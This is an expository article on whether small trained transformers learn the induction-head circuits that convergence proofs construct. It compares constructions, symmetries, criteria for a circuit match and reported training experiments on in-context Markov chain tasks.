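# Whether small trained transformers learn the circuits that convergence proofs construct

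## The circuit in question and what counts as a match

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in laboratory tasks, arbitrary symbols) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights. In a trained network nobody writes them by hand. They result from gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that tend to lower the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the actual next tokens. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from the trained weights what the network computes.

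The usual unit of explanation in that field is the circuit, a set of attention heads or weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit has to make explicit how its components causally interact, so a list of active parts is not enough.

Theorists have proved that in a few simplified two-layer transformers, gradient descent from a specified starting point drives the weights to one specific circuit, usually the two-head induction circuit described below. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary small transformers also learn that circuit, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "the same circuit".

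### Where a head attends and what it copies

Each position in the sequence has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps each layer's output available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

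Attention heads move information between positions, and each head has two jobs. The first is where to look. At position $i$ the head computes a score for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, from the two residual-stream vectors:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

The $i$ side of this product is the query and the $j$ side is the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head's other job is to determine what gets copied. It multiplies each $x_j$ by another matrix, $W_{OV}$, averages the results using the attention weights, and adds the average to the residual stream at position $i$. The two matrices are separate, so two heads can attend to the same positions and copy different things from them.

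With one layer, the scores can depend only on the tokens and positions themselves. A second-layer head reads residual streams to which the first layer has already written, and the first layer's output can enter its query, its key or the content it copies. The induction circuit uses the key. (All heads add into one shared vector, so their contributions can overlap. Some proofs avoid this with a disentangled transformer, which gives each head's output a slot of its own.)

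### The induction circuit, position by position

Take a sequence that begins A B, continues with other tokens, and ends in a second A. The circuit should predict B.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At position 2, which holds B, it records in the residual stream that the previous token was A, using different directions from those that encode A as the current token. It does the same at every later position, including the final A, where the circuit doesn't use this information.

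In the second layer, the induction head at the final position forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the predecessor entries that the first layer wrote. Only position 2 matches well, so it receives nearly all of the attention. The head copies the token there, B, and the output layer raises B's probability. The attention lands on B, one place after A, entirely because of the previous-token head, which the second head's attention pattern alone doesn't show.

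The name "induction head" does not always refer to this mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by behaviour so that the definition also works in large models, where the weights are hard to read. When a random sequence is repeated, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. A later article on the attention viewer HeadVis, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes heads in the middle layers of a larger model that do a fuzzier kind of induction, not directly on tokens, which the standard induction score does not track. Convergence proofs concern the mechanism, so a high behavioural score is only a first hint that a trained model's mechanism matches the one in a proof.

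### The in-context Markov chain task

Most of the proofs use a task in which the circuit has to count. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each token depends only on the one before it, through a table of transition probabilities. In the in-context Markov chain task, every training sequence comes from a freshly drawn table, so memorising a table doesn't help and the network has to estimate the current one from the sequence itself. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses alphabets of two or three tokens, with every possible row of the table equally likely. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) treats the same task as a special case of a wider family.

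The natural estimate of the probability that $s'$ comes next, given that the current token is $s_T$, is a ratio of counts:

$$\hat\pi(s' \mid s_T) = \frac{\#\{i : s_{i-1} = s_T \text{ and } s_i = s'\}}{\#\{i : s_{i-1} = s_T\}}$$

The numerator counts the pairs "current token, then $s'$". The denominator counts how often the current token has been a predecessor at all. An induction circuit computes this ratio if its second head spreads attention evenly over all the matches instead of picking one. Here it is on the ten tokens c a b b a b a c b a:

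| Position | Token | Predecessor written by layer 1 | Attention from position 10 in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | none | 0 |
| 2 | a | c | 0 |
| 3 | b | a | 1/3 |
| 4 | b | b | 0 |
| 5 | a | b | 0 |
| 6 | b | a | 1/3 |
| 7 | a | b | 0 |
| 8 | c | a | 1/3 |
| 9 | b | c | 0 |
| 10 | a | b | 0 |

The current token is a. It has appeared three times before, followed twice by b and once by c. The head averages the tokens at positions 3, 6 and 8 and outputs 2/3 for b, 1/3 for c and 0 for a.

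The exact thirds are a limiting case. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, softmax puts about 98 per cent of the attention on the three right positions, and the share approaches 100 per cent as the match score grows. Without the previous-token head, all ten scores would be equal, and the output would be the plain token frequencies, 0.4 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.2 for c. Edelman and colleagues found that their transformers predicted roughly from token frequencies like these for a long stretch of training before the induction circuit formed.

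### Constructions, proofs and findings

A construction of this circuit is an explicit choice of weights that solves the task. Edelman and colleagues give one for a two-layer transformer with a single head per layer, and Nichani and colleagues give one for the disentangled version. A construction shows that the architecture can represent the solution, but it doesn't show whether training would find it.

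A convergence proof shows that a specified training procedure, started from a specified initialization, drives the weights to a specified solution. The main theorem of Nichani and colleagues does this for a reduced model with only two trainable matrices, one per layer, trained one after the other. For long enough sequences, training brings the loss close to its minimum and the first layer's attention to the correct earlier token within order $1/T$ of 1, where $T$ is the sequence length.

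An interpretability finding describes networks that someone trained and then examined. Nichani and colleagues also trained disentangled transformers with all the weights free, and found that the weights stayed small except in three blocks, which took the constructed form. They then built the reduced model for their theorem by fixing the other weights at zero. The experiment and the theorem therefore agree, but this is not an independent test, because the experiment suggested what to prove.

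### Differences that should not count

Two networks can have very different weights and still perform the same computation. The heads in a layer add their outputs together, so their order is arbitrary, and head 3 in one training run may be head 7 in the next. Inside a head, only the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ matter, and infinitely many pairs of smaller matrices give the same product. The residual stream also has no preferred axes, so rotating the whole space changes no output if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to match. *ARO* (2026) gives this as an exact result for transformers with RMSNorm, which rescales each vector by its overall size. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, show how to rewrite the older LayerNorm so that the result carries over. However, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging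 to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that some ways of encoding position, such as rotary embeddings, restrict which pairs of smaller matrices are equivalent inside a head.

Theus and colleagues used these symmetries to align independently trained GPT-2 models, and found little or no extra loss along a straight path between the aligned weights. When models are aligned by reordering alone, the loss often rises along that path.

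The induction circuit has another symmetry, because adding the same constant to every attention score doesn't change the softmax output. Nichani and colleagues construct the second layer's matching matrix as $\beta I$, a multiple of the identity, but in their proof gradient descent moves it along $I - \frac{1}{S}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $S$ is the size of the alphabet. That matrix has different entries from the identity, with negative numbers in place of zeros, but at equal scale the two produce identical attention.

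### Six levels of match

With those differences set aside, a trained model can agree with the circuit in a proof at any of six levels:

1. Equal loss: the average loss is the same.
2. Equal input-output function: both give the same probabilities on every sequence, including sequences unlike the training data.
3. Equal attention patterns: corresponding heads attend to the same positions with the same weights.
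4. Equal weights up to symmetry: the matrices coincide once someone has relabelled the heads and rotated the hidden coordinates.
5. Equal response to intervention: removing or altering corresponding parts changes the output in the same way.
6. Equal order of learning: the parts form in the same sequence during training.

Loss is the easiest criterion to check, but it is the weakest evidence of a match. When all tables are equally likely, the best predictor for the Markov chain task is the Bayesian estimate, which adds one to each count. It gives $(c+1)/(N+k)$ for a token that has followed $c$ times out of $N$ in an alphabet of $k$. On the ten tokens above, this yields 1/2 for b, 1/3 for c and 1/6 for a, whereas the counting ratio yields 2/3, 1/3 and 0. But with 300 earlier occurrences in the same proportions, the two estimates for b are 0.663 and 0.667, and the average losses are almost the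 same. Edelman and colleagues therefore also measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those of each candidate strategy, which compares the functions themselves, though only on the data they sampled. They also trained transformers on altered distributions of tables and tested them on the original one, but there they compared how fast the models learned. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) observes that all of this work assumed unlimited training data.

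Even if the functions agree everywhere, the attention patterns can differ, because there is more than one way to do induction. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm, available to models that keep position information in the residual stream. In one version, the first-layer head at position 10 attends to the copies of a (positions 2, 5, 7 and 10 itself) and copies back their positions. The second head then attends one place later, to positions 3, 6 and 8. The output is the same 2/3 and 1/3, but in the circuit of the proofs the first-layer head at position 10 attends to position 9.

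Matching attention patterns do not determine the weights either. The reduced model of Nichani and colleagues stores "attend to the previous token" as a table with one entry for each pair of positions, while Edelman and colleagues use one number for each distance, largest at distance one. Both give the same pattern on every sequence of the training length, but no relabelling or rotation turns one into the other, and only the second can extend the pattern to longer sequences. Something similar may hold between runs of a single architecture. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes the hypothesis that runs from different random starts have the same internal activations up to a rotation, while the weights that produce them do not line up in the same way.

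Whether networks with matching weights respond alike to interventions depends on which symmetries "up to symmetry" includes. If it covers only reordering and rotation, equal weights guarantee equal responses, provided the intervention follows the relabelling. Theus and colleagues also allow a head to be split into two partial copies that have the same attention pattern and divide $W_{OV}$ between them, which leaves their summed output unchanged. In the unsplit ten-token example, removing the previous-token head reduces the attention on the right positions from 98 per cent to 30. If the head is split into two half-strength copies, removing one halves the match score to 2.5 and leaves 84 per cent of the attention on the right positions. A researcher who removed heads one at a time would therefore call the head essential in the first network and each copy fairly dispensable in the second.

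Interventions are the standard evidence that a circuit works as claimed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the two usual tests, necessity and sufficiency. Removing the circuit should hurt performance, and the circuit alone should reproduce the behaviour. More than one explanation can pass such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks without attention on Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that replicated the same behaviour, and several algorithms that were causally aligned with the same network.

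Finally, two networks can finish with the same circuit and respond alike to every removal, yet have learned its parts in opposite orders. Nichani and colleagues train the first layer to completion before they train the second. In the minimal model of Edelman and colleagues, where both layers train together, the first gradient step already pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens, and the first layer begins to favour the previous position only at the next step. Edelman and colleagues saw signs of the same order in full transformers, but call that evidence less clear. Part of the conflict is only apparent, because Nichani and colleagues start the second layer at a small multiple of the identity, which already points in the right direction, and the gradient that trains the first layer is proportional to that multiple.

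## Proofs for tokens with several parents

In the in-context Markov chain task, each token has one parent, meaning one earlier token on which its probabilities depend. The counting ratio extends easily to tokens with more than one parent. Suppose each token depends on the two before it. The sequence c a b b a b a c b a ends in "b a", and that pair has occurred twice before, followed once by b and once by c. The estimate is 1/2 each, whereas matching on the final a alone gave 2/3 for b and 1/3 for c.

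The circuit is harder to extend to several parents because one previous-token head no longer supplies enough information and the second layer has to check several tokens at once. If the parents can be at any distance, the model also has to learn which earlier positions matter. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) prove that a simplified transformer can learn to do all of this, under strong assumptions about how training starts. In their version of the in-context Markov chain task, each token depends on $n$ earlier tokens, which are at fixed distances but need not be adjacent.

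### Copier, selector and classifier

Chen and colleagues' model is a disentangled transformer with two attention layers and a feed-forward layer between them. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. The researchers call the three parts the copier, the selector and the classifier.

The copier is the first attention layer. Each of its $H$ heads has $M$ trainable numbers, one for each of the last $M$ positions. The softmax of these numbers is the head's attention pattern, so the pattern does not depend on the tokens. If head $h$ puts all its attention $h$ places back, its output $v_l^{(h)}$ at position $l$ is the token $x_{l-h}$.

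The selector is the feed-forward layer. It has one weight $c_S$ for every set $S$ of at most $D$ heads, and it turns the copied tokens into features whose similarity between two positions is a polynomial:

$$\langle \phi(v_l), \phi(v_{l'}) \rangle = \sum_S c_S^2 \prod_{h \in S} \langle v_l^{(h)}, v_{l'}^{(h)} \rangle$$

When the heads copy cleanly, each inner product on the right is 1 if the two tokens agree and 0 if they don't. The product for $S$ is then 1 only if the two positions agree on every token in $S$. A normalization step divides everything by the sum of the $c_S^2$, so only a set's share of that sum matters.

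The classifier is the second attention layer, which has one head and one trainable number, $a$. It compares the features at the position to be predicted with those at each earlier position, multiplies the similarities by $a$, applies softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average the tokens. With three heads, a window of three and sets of at most two heads, the whole model has 17 trainable numbers: nine in the copier, seven in the selector and one in the classifier.

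Suppose the selector puts all its weight on a single set $S^*$, the heads in $S^*$ copy cleanly, and $a$ is large. The model then outputs the average of the tokens at all earlier positions whose $S^*$ tokens match the current ones. If none match, it averages all the tokens. Chen and colleagues call this the generalized induction head, and with one parent it reduces to the ordinary induction circuit.

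### How training picks the set

$S^*$ need not be the set of true parents. It is the set that maximizes a modified form of chi-squared mutual information:

$$\tilde I(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{e} \frac{\mu(e \mid Z_S)^2}{\mu(e)} - 1\right) \mu(Z_S)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run distribution of the chain, $Z_S$ is the tokens at the positions in $S$, and $e$ runs over the possible next tokens. The average is over transition tables and histories. The bracket is zero if knowing $Z_S$ leaves the next token's probabilities unchanged, and it grows as $Z_S$ narrows them down. The last factor, $\mu(Z_S)$, is the probability of the history itself. Without it, the average would be the ordinary chi-squared mutual information $I(S)$, which drives the first layer's gradient in the one-parent proof of Nichani and colleagues.

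This factor comes out of the gradient. At the start of training $a$ is tiny and the second layer attends almost evenly to everything. Raising $c_S$ slightly lifts the attention on every earlier position that matches on $S$. The benefit depends on how much a match tells about the next token, but also on how often a match occurs, and long histories rarely repeat. Chen and colleagues derive that, up to small errors,

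$$\frac{d}{dt} \log c_S^2 \approx \frac{4a}{C}\, \tilde I(S) - f(t)$$

where $C$ is the sum of the $c_S^2$ and $f(t)$ is the same for every set. The set with the largest $\tilde I$ therefore grows fastest.

If all histories are equally likely in the long run, the rule becomes very simple. With an alphabet of $d$ tokens,

$$\log \tilde I(S) = \log I(S) - |S| \log d$$

so each token added to the set divides the score by $d$. Take three tokens, and suppose that the better parent alone gives $I = 0.5$ and both parents together give 1.2. The scores are $0.5/3 = 0.167$ and $1.2/9 = 0.133$. The rule keeps one parent and drops the other, even though the second parent more than doubles the information.

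This is not rare, because a second parent stays only if it multiplies the information by more than $d$, and $I$ cannot exceed $d - 1$ in this uniform setting. With three tokens, the second parent is therefore always dropped when the first alone carries more than 2/3, out of a possible 2. With ten tokens, the threshold is 0.9 out of a possible 9. The rule is more likely to keep parents that are informative only together. For example, if the next token is the sum of its two parents modulo 3, apart from a little noise, neither parent is informative alone, but the pair scores close to $2/9$ and both stay.

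Chen and colleagues identify two cases in which the uniform rule is sure to return exactly the true parents: when there is only one parent, and when the number of parents is known and the selector contains only sets of that size. Otherwise $S^*$ may omit a parent or include an informative token that isn't a parent, though it never has more members than there are parents. In their simulation, they chose the distribution of tables so that $S^*$ equals the set of parents.

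They describe the rule as a balance between information and complexity, because in a short context exact matches on a long history may be too rare to give a good estimate. That is a sensible reason to prefer small sets, but the formula for $\tilde I$ does not contain the context length $L$. In the worked case, the rule excludes the second parent however long the context gets, and the loss stays above its minimum. The theorem proves convergence to the generalized induction head, which sometimes predicts less well than other circuits the same architecture could represent. A trained network that used both parents would have lower loss than the theorem's circuit and would not match it.

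### Three stages at three speeds

The theorem covers staged training with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It assumes that every transition probability stays above some positive constant and that $L$ is large.

In the first stage, only the selector's weights $c_S$ change. The ratio of $c_{S^*}$ to every other weight grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to $a$ and to the gap between the best and second-best values of $\tilde I$. This stage is therefore slow when the top two sets have nearly equal values.

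In the second stage, only the copier's position numbers change. For the heads in $S^*$, the remaining attention on the wrong positions shrinks roughly as one over the training time. Heads outside $S^*$ have almost no effect on the output, so they receive almost no gradient. This stage takes time of order $L/a$, compared with $(\log L)/a$ for the first.

In the third stage only $a$ changes. It grows faster than exponentially up to an elbow, then very slowly. Chen and colleagues call the slow growth logarithmic, but the rate in their theorem is of order $1/a$, which taken literally would make $a$ grow like the square root of time. The analysis covers values of $a$ up to $(\log L)/8$, where the model differs from the exact generalized induction head by at most order $L^{-1/8}$. This is a weak guarantee at realistic lengths, since the context has to grow by a factor of 100 million for the bound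 to shrink by a factor of ten.

Chen and colleagues use the stages to simplify the analysis. They argue that the learning speeds differ so much that the same order should appear when all the weights train together. That is plausible, but the theorem does not cover joint training. The theorem also keeps the selector frozen after the first stage, so it does not show whether joint training would bring back a dropped parent once $a$ has grown.

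### Heads that start in the right place

The first stage works only if the heads already copy different tokens. Otherwise the products in the selector would not test for matches at all. Chen and colleagues secure this by assumption. In their Assumption 3.3, head $h$ starts with a larger number for the position $h$ places back than for any other, and the difference is at least

$$\Delta w = \log(M-1) - \log\left[\left(1 + \frac{\Delta \tilde I}{14\, \tilde I(S^*)}\right)^{\frac{1}{2H}} - 1\right]$$

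where $\Delta \tilde I$ is the gap between the best set and the runner-up. The same assumption keeps the initial $a$ at or below order $L^{-3/2}$.

They describe the condition on the heads as "slightly breaking the symmetry" between them. It is stronger than that. Putting $\Delta w$ through the softmax shows that each head must start with at least a fraction $(1 + \Delta \tilde I / 14 \tilde I(S^*))^{-1/2H}$ of its attention on its own position. In the worked case, with three heads, a window of three and no other set scoring in between, that is 99.8 per cent. The most favourable data possible would have a gap as large as $\tilde I(S^*)$ itself, and three heads would still have to start at 98.9 per cent. (The simulation starts at about 91 per cent, so the theorem's condition is probably stricter than training needs.)

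The theorem assumes that heads are already assigned to positions, so it does not show whether heads that start without assigned positions end up with one parent each. It does prove which of the assigned heads the selector will use, and that training sharpens them further. Nichani and colleagues had also been unable to derive the assignment. They name the symmetry between heads as the difficulty in extending their own proof to several parents, and in their experiments they had to start from small random weights to break it.

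### Other circuits for the same estimate

A transformer can also compute these estimates without using one head per parent. The alternatives below are constructions, and none comes with a proof that training reaches it when tokens have several parents.

The construction of Nichani and colleagues is the closest to that of Chen and colleagues. It has $k$ first-layer heads, each of which copies one of the $k$ parents. But it has no feed-forward layer, and its second layer adds up the agreements instead of multiplying them. With very large weights this makes no difference as long as the current history has occurred often before. If the history has never occurred, the model of Chen and colleagues outputs the average of all tokens, while that of Nichani and colleagues outputs the current token again, because the final position always matches itself. Histories without an earlier match would therefore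 distinguish the two constructions even when their losses are nearly equal.

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) shows that depth can replace heads. With one head per layer and no feed-forward layers, the first layer combines each token with the one before it. The second layer adds the same kind of summary from two places back, which makes the window four tokens long, and each further layer doubles the window. The number of layers therefore grows as $\log_2 k$. The theorem's exact count, $\log_2(k+1)$ rounded up, seems to leave out the final matching layer, because for $k = 6$ it gives three layers, and the paper's own lower bound rules this out for attention patterns of this kind.

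With layer normalization, Rajaraman and colleagues need only three layers with one head each, for any $k$. The first layer stores the last $k$ tokens in one vector. Its head attends to them with weights in the proportions 1, 2, 4 and so on, with the most weight on the oldest token, so the vector also records their order. The second layer stores the same kind of summary shifted by one place, and the third compares the two.

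Comparing such vectors by their plain inner product would fail, because a different history can score higher than an identical one. If the current history is a, preceded by b, its vector is one part a and two parts b. Its inner product with an identical history is $1 + 4 = 5$, but its inner product with the history "b b", whose vector is three parts b, is 6. Layer normalization rescales all vectors to length one, after which the identical history scores 1 and "b b" scores 0.89.

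*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) removes one more layer. Its single first-layer head summarizes the $k$ tokens before position $n$, with weights proportional to powers of three:

$$V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i\, e_{x_{n-i}}$$

where $e_x$ is the vector that stands for token $x$. The second layer also needs the summary that ends at position $n$ itself. In the earlier construction this took a separate layer, and a second head in the first layer would do as well. Here the feed-forward layer computes it from what is already there:

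$$U_n = e_{x_n} + V_n - 3^k e_{x_{n-k}}$$

The layer has to identify the oldest token before subtracting it, and the powers of three let it do so. The oldest token contributes $3^k$ to its entry in $V_n$, while all the others together contribute less than half of that, so a threshold separates it from them. Two layers with one head each are then enough for any $k$, but the number of bits per weight has to grow with $k$.

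*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction in which several heads together pick out the token two places back. It uses ALiBi, a position code that lowers a head's score in proportion to distance. Attention can then only fall or rise steadily with distance, so no single head can pick out that token. Suppose one head attends only to the previous token, and another spreads weights of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on over the previous token and those before it. Subtracting 0.9 times the first head's output from the second's and dividing by 0.09 leaves the token two places back, plus a tenth of the one before that and smaller remainders. Someone who looked only at the attention patterns would see two previous-token heads, one of them slightly blurred, and neither would look like the head that fetches the second parent.

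In the theorem, the error falls as $(C/H)^q$, where $H$ is the number of heads, $q$ is any chosen power, and $C$ is proportional to the length of the history. The number of heads therefore has to grow with the length of the history. The feed-forward layer is needed only if the second layer compares histories by something more general than an inner product.

| Construction | Attention layers | First-layer heads | Job of the feed-forward layer or normalization |
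|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | one per position in the window | selects which copied tokens have to match |
| Nichani and colleagues | 2 | $k$ | none |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, attention only | about $\log_2 k$ | 1 | none |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, with normalization | 3 | 1 | gives all history vectors the same length |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 1 | computes the second history summary and equalizes lengths |
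| Wang and colleagues | 2 | grows in proportion to history length | none, or computes a general similarity |

Some evidence suggests that trained transformers learn the compressed versions. In 2024 Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers with one head per layer for longer than usual. Two-layer models learned chains in which each token has four parents, and three-layer models learned chains with eight, the largest number tested. Edelman and colleagues had reported that their single-head models could not do better than one-parent statistics. In 2025 *What One Cannot, Two Can* showed the attention of a trained two-layer, one-head model on chains with three parents. In the first layer, attention rises from one place back to three places back and is zero beyond that, as in the construction. This agreement is only in attention patterns and does not show that the feed-forward layer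 does the subtraction. The paper's convergence theorem covers chains with one parent and assumes that the feed-forward layer is already correct.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers or normalization needs more than $k - 3$ first-layer heads for a second-layer head to single out exact matches of $k$ tokens. The result assumes that first-layer attention depends only on position. A small network with normalization that solves the task can therefore have a very different circuit from the one Chen and colleagues analyse.

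### Why the induction head comes late

Wang and colleagues also prove a result about the order of learning, for a target with two parts. The first part is to output the token two places before the current one, a rule that is the same in every sequence. They call this a 4-gram because, in their usage, a 4-gram predicts a token from the three before it, and this is the simplest rule that uses the earliest of those three. The second part is ordinary one-parent induction, the in-context 2-gram. The two answers go to separate outputs, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the first relative to the second. The tokens are random real numbers, and the loss is the squared error.

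The model has six trainable numbers. Training the first layer alone turns its only head into a previous-token head, which both jobs then use. With that head frozen, the second layer trains from a small initial value $\sigma$ and goes through four phases. Within a time that does not depend on the sequence length $L$, the 4-gram loss falls to 1 per cent of its starting value or less, while at least 99 per cent of the induction loss remains. Then comes a plateau, which lasts for a time of order

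$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\, L\, \log(1/\sigma)}{w^2}$$

where $w$ measures how sharply the target's induction head matches. After the plateau the induction loss drops, and finally both losses converge to zero.

The delay has two causes. First, the induction head has to learn a product of query and key weights. While both are small, the gradient on each is proportional to the other, so they grow exponentially from almost nothing, which gives the factor $\log(1/\sigma)$. By contrast, the 4-gram head only has to learn a position, and its gradient is sizeable from the start. Second, the induction task accounts for only a small share of the initial loss, and that share shrinks as $L$ and $\alpha$ grow. This gives the rest of the formula. An experiment can check two predictions that follow from it. Doubling the sequence length should roughly double the plateau, and so should reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01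 to 0.0001.

The theorem gives the same order of magnitude for the time when the induction loss starts to fall and the time when it is almost gone. The evidence that the drop is sudden therefore comes from the exponential growth of the weights, which the theorem also proves, and from the simulated curves. As with Chen and colleagues, the second-layer heads have separate jobs from the start. One has no query and key weights and the other has no position code, so each can learn only its own job and the two jobs never compete for a head.

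## Training the proofs' own simplified models

Each of these theorems fixes the order in which the layers train, the weights they start from, or the job of each head, all of which ordinary training leaves open. A direct check is to train a proof's architecture with some of these restrictions lifted. If the constructed circuit still appears, the lifted restrictions only made the proof easier. If something else appears, the theorem may depend on them.

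### One head per layer, all weights free

In 2024, Nichani and colleagues trained the full disentangled transformer behind their reduced model. It had one head per layer, and the data were sequences of 20 tokens from an alphabet of 10 symbols. The model had 5,700 trainable entries, of which the construction uses 600: a 20-by-20 block of position scores in the first layer, a 10-by-10 block of token matches in the second, and a 10-by-10 block in the output matrix. They started all the entries at zero and trained them together for $2^{17}$ steps, about 131,000. The three blocks took the form given by the construction, and the other 5,100 entries stayed small.

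The first layer's position block also took the shape of the graph that links tokens to their parents in two other tasks, so the result did not depend on the parent being the previous token. In the second task, the tokens came in pairs, and each even position's parent was the odd position before it. In the third, the parents were random earlier positions.

The model can therefore learn the final circuit without the theorem's separate training stages, prepared second layer or fixed output matrix. But it must have learned the parts in a different order than in the theorem, because when every matrix starts at zero, the first gradient step can change only the output matrix. Gradients reach the attention layers through that matrix, so they are zero until it changes.

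The run also lies well outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires sequences that are long compared with the alphabet, but a sequence of 20 tokens contains only 18 transitions for 10 symbols, fewer than two each. The tables were very uneven, which probably helped. The researchers drew each row from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability tables, with parameter 0.1. Two tokens that follow the same symbol then agree 55 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent if all symbols were equally likely. A single earlier occurrence is therefore a good guide, so an induction circuit is useful even in a short sequence. The run is evidence that the circuit forms under broader conditions than the proof covers, but it doesn't test the proof's bound on the loss.

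The only summary number is the average first-layer attention from a token to its parent, which was 0.837 (standard deviation 0.054) over 20 random graphs with an alphabet of three. This is 0.163 short of 1, or about $3/T$ at $T = 20$. That is compatible with the theorem's bound of order $1/T$, but only measurements at different lengths could show whether the shortfall shrinks at that rate.

### As many heads as parents

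Nichani and colleagues did not prove a convergence theorem for tokens with several parents, but they gave a construction with one first-layer head per parent. They trained models on three such tasks. In two of them, each token depended on the previous two or three tokens. In the third, the parents of position $i$ were position $i-1$ and a position about halfway back to the start. Each layer had as many heads as there were parents. In all three models, each first-layer head learned to attend to one parent.

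Starting from small random weights, the heads divided the parents between them and kept the same division along the whole sequence. This consistency is notable because every position has its own row of scores, so a head could have attended one place back at some positions and two places back at others. The construction would then have failed, because its second layer compares what a head copied at one position with what the same head copied at another.

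The trained models do not fully match the construction, though. The construction has one head in the second layer, whereas the trained models had two or three. The evidence for the match is the first layer's attention, which doesn't show how the second-layer heads divided the matching. The first layer also had no spare heads, so training could not have produced two heads for the same parent without leaving another parent with none.

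### The selector, trained in stages and all at once

Chen and colleagues ran two simulations in 2024, both with an alphabet of three symbols and sequences of 100 tokens, where each token depends on the previous two. They used 9,000 chains for training and 1,000 for validation. The model has three heads and a window of three, but each token has only two parents, so the third head has no parent to copy.

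The first simulation follows the theorem's three stages. Each head starts with a position weight of 3 for its assigned place and 0.01 for the two others. Its share of attention on the assigned place is therefore

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + 2e^{0.01}} = \frac{20.09}{22.11} \approx 0.91$$

before any training. From there the run goes as the theorem predicts. The selector's weight moves to the correct pair of heads within a few passes through the data. In the second stage the first two heads sharpen, while the third stays near its starting values. In the last stage the attention scale $a$ rises quickly and then slowly.

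This is a fair test of the proof's approximations, because even on the most favourable data the heads start below the 98.9 per cent that the theorem requires. But training only had to supply the last 9 per cent, so it barely tests whether heads find their parents.

The second simulation trained everything together for 10,000 epochs. It started from position weights of 1 and 0.01, which put about 57 per cent of each head's attention on its assigned place, compared with 33 per cent if attention were even. At first the selector gave the most weight to the wrong pair, the tokens two and three places back. Later the correct pair had the most weight, and the loss fell sharply. In the theorem the correct pair's share of the selector's weight approaches 1, but in the simulation it stopped near 0.6, and two other sets kept about 0.2 each.

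The data may explain why training moved towards the wrong pair. Chen and colleagues drew their tables from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.01, so two tokens that follow the same pair of parents agree about 98 per cent of the time. Because the chain is nearly deterministic, the tokens two and three places back almost determine the token one place back, and therefore the next token too. This makes the wrong pair nearly as informative as the right one. The theorem's penalty for rare histories doesn't separate them either, because in the long run a given pair of tokens is equally common at both distances. Since the gap is so small, heads that copy a mixture of three tokens could plausibly be enough to make training favour the wrong pair.

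The effect of the leftover shares depends on which sets hold them. If both sets contain only true parents, positions where both parents match still get the full score, and a large $a$ concentrates attention on them. If both sets include the third token, a position that matches on all three tokens scores 1 and one that matches only on the parents scores 0.6. At $a = 10$, the first would get 55 times as much attention as the second, so the model would come close to matching on all three tokens even though the correct pair has the largest share.

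The jointly trained model is fuller, with query, key and value matrices in the first layer, and in its equations the second layer also compares the heads' outputs directly. It can therefore distinguish good matches from bad ones without a clean selector, which may be why the correct pair stopped at 0.6.

Chen and colleagues describe the end state as comparable to that of the simplified model. This is reasonable for the heads, since the first two did concentrate on their parents, but it overstates the similarity for the selector. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training in stages, because the second run changed the architecture and the starting weights as well as the schedule. Training the simplified model jointly from weights of 3, and in stages from weights of 1, would separate these causes.

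They also tested the stage-trained model on less predictable tables and on lengths from 10 to 1,000. Its loss generally fell as the sequences grew, but rose slightly just above the training length for the least predictable tables. This is consistent with a circuit that counts matches, although other ways of matching histories would also benefit from longer sequences.

### Nineteen numbers

Proofs still commonly relied on training the layers in stages. In the convergence theorem of *What One Cannot, Two Can* (August 2025), the first layer's position weights are trained before the second layer's attention. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) train all the layers together, but instead of convergence they prove that training can reach only a very small part of the space of possible weights.

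The task is simpler than the in-context Markov chain task because the model only has to copy one label, without averaging. The model is given $N$ pairs of an item and its label, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors with $D$ entries. Each item also has a random position vector $p$, and its label has $Mp$, where the fixed matrix $M$ swaps the two halves of $p$. A head can use $M$ to find the item that belongs to a label.

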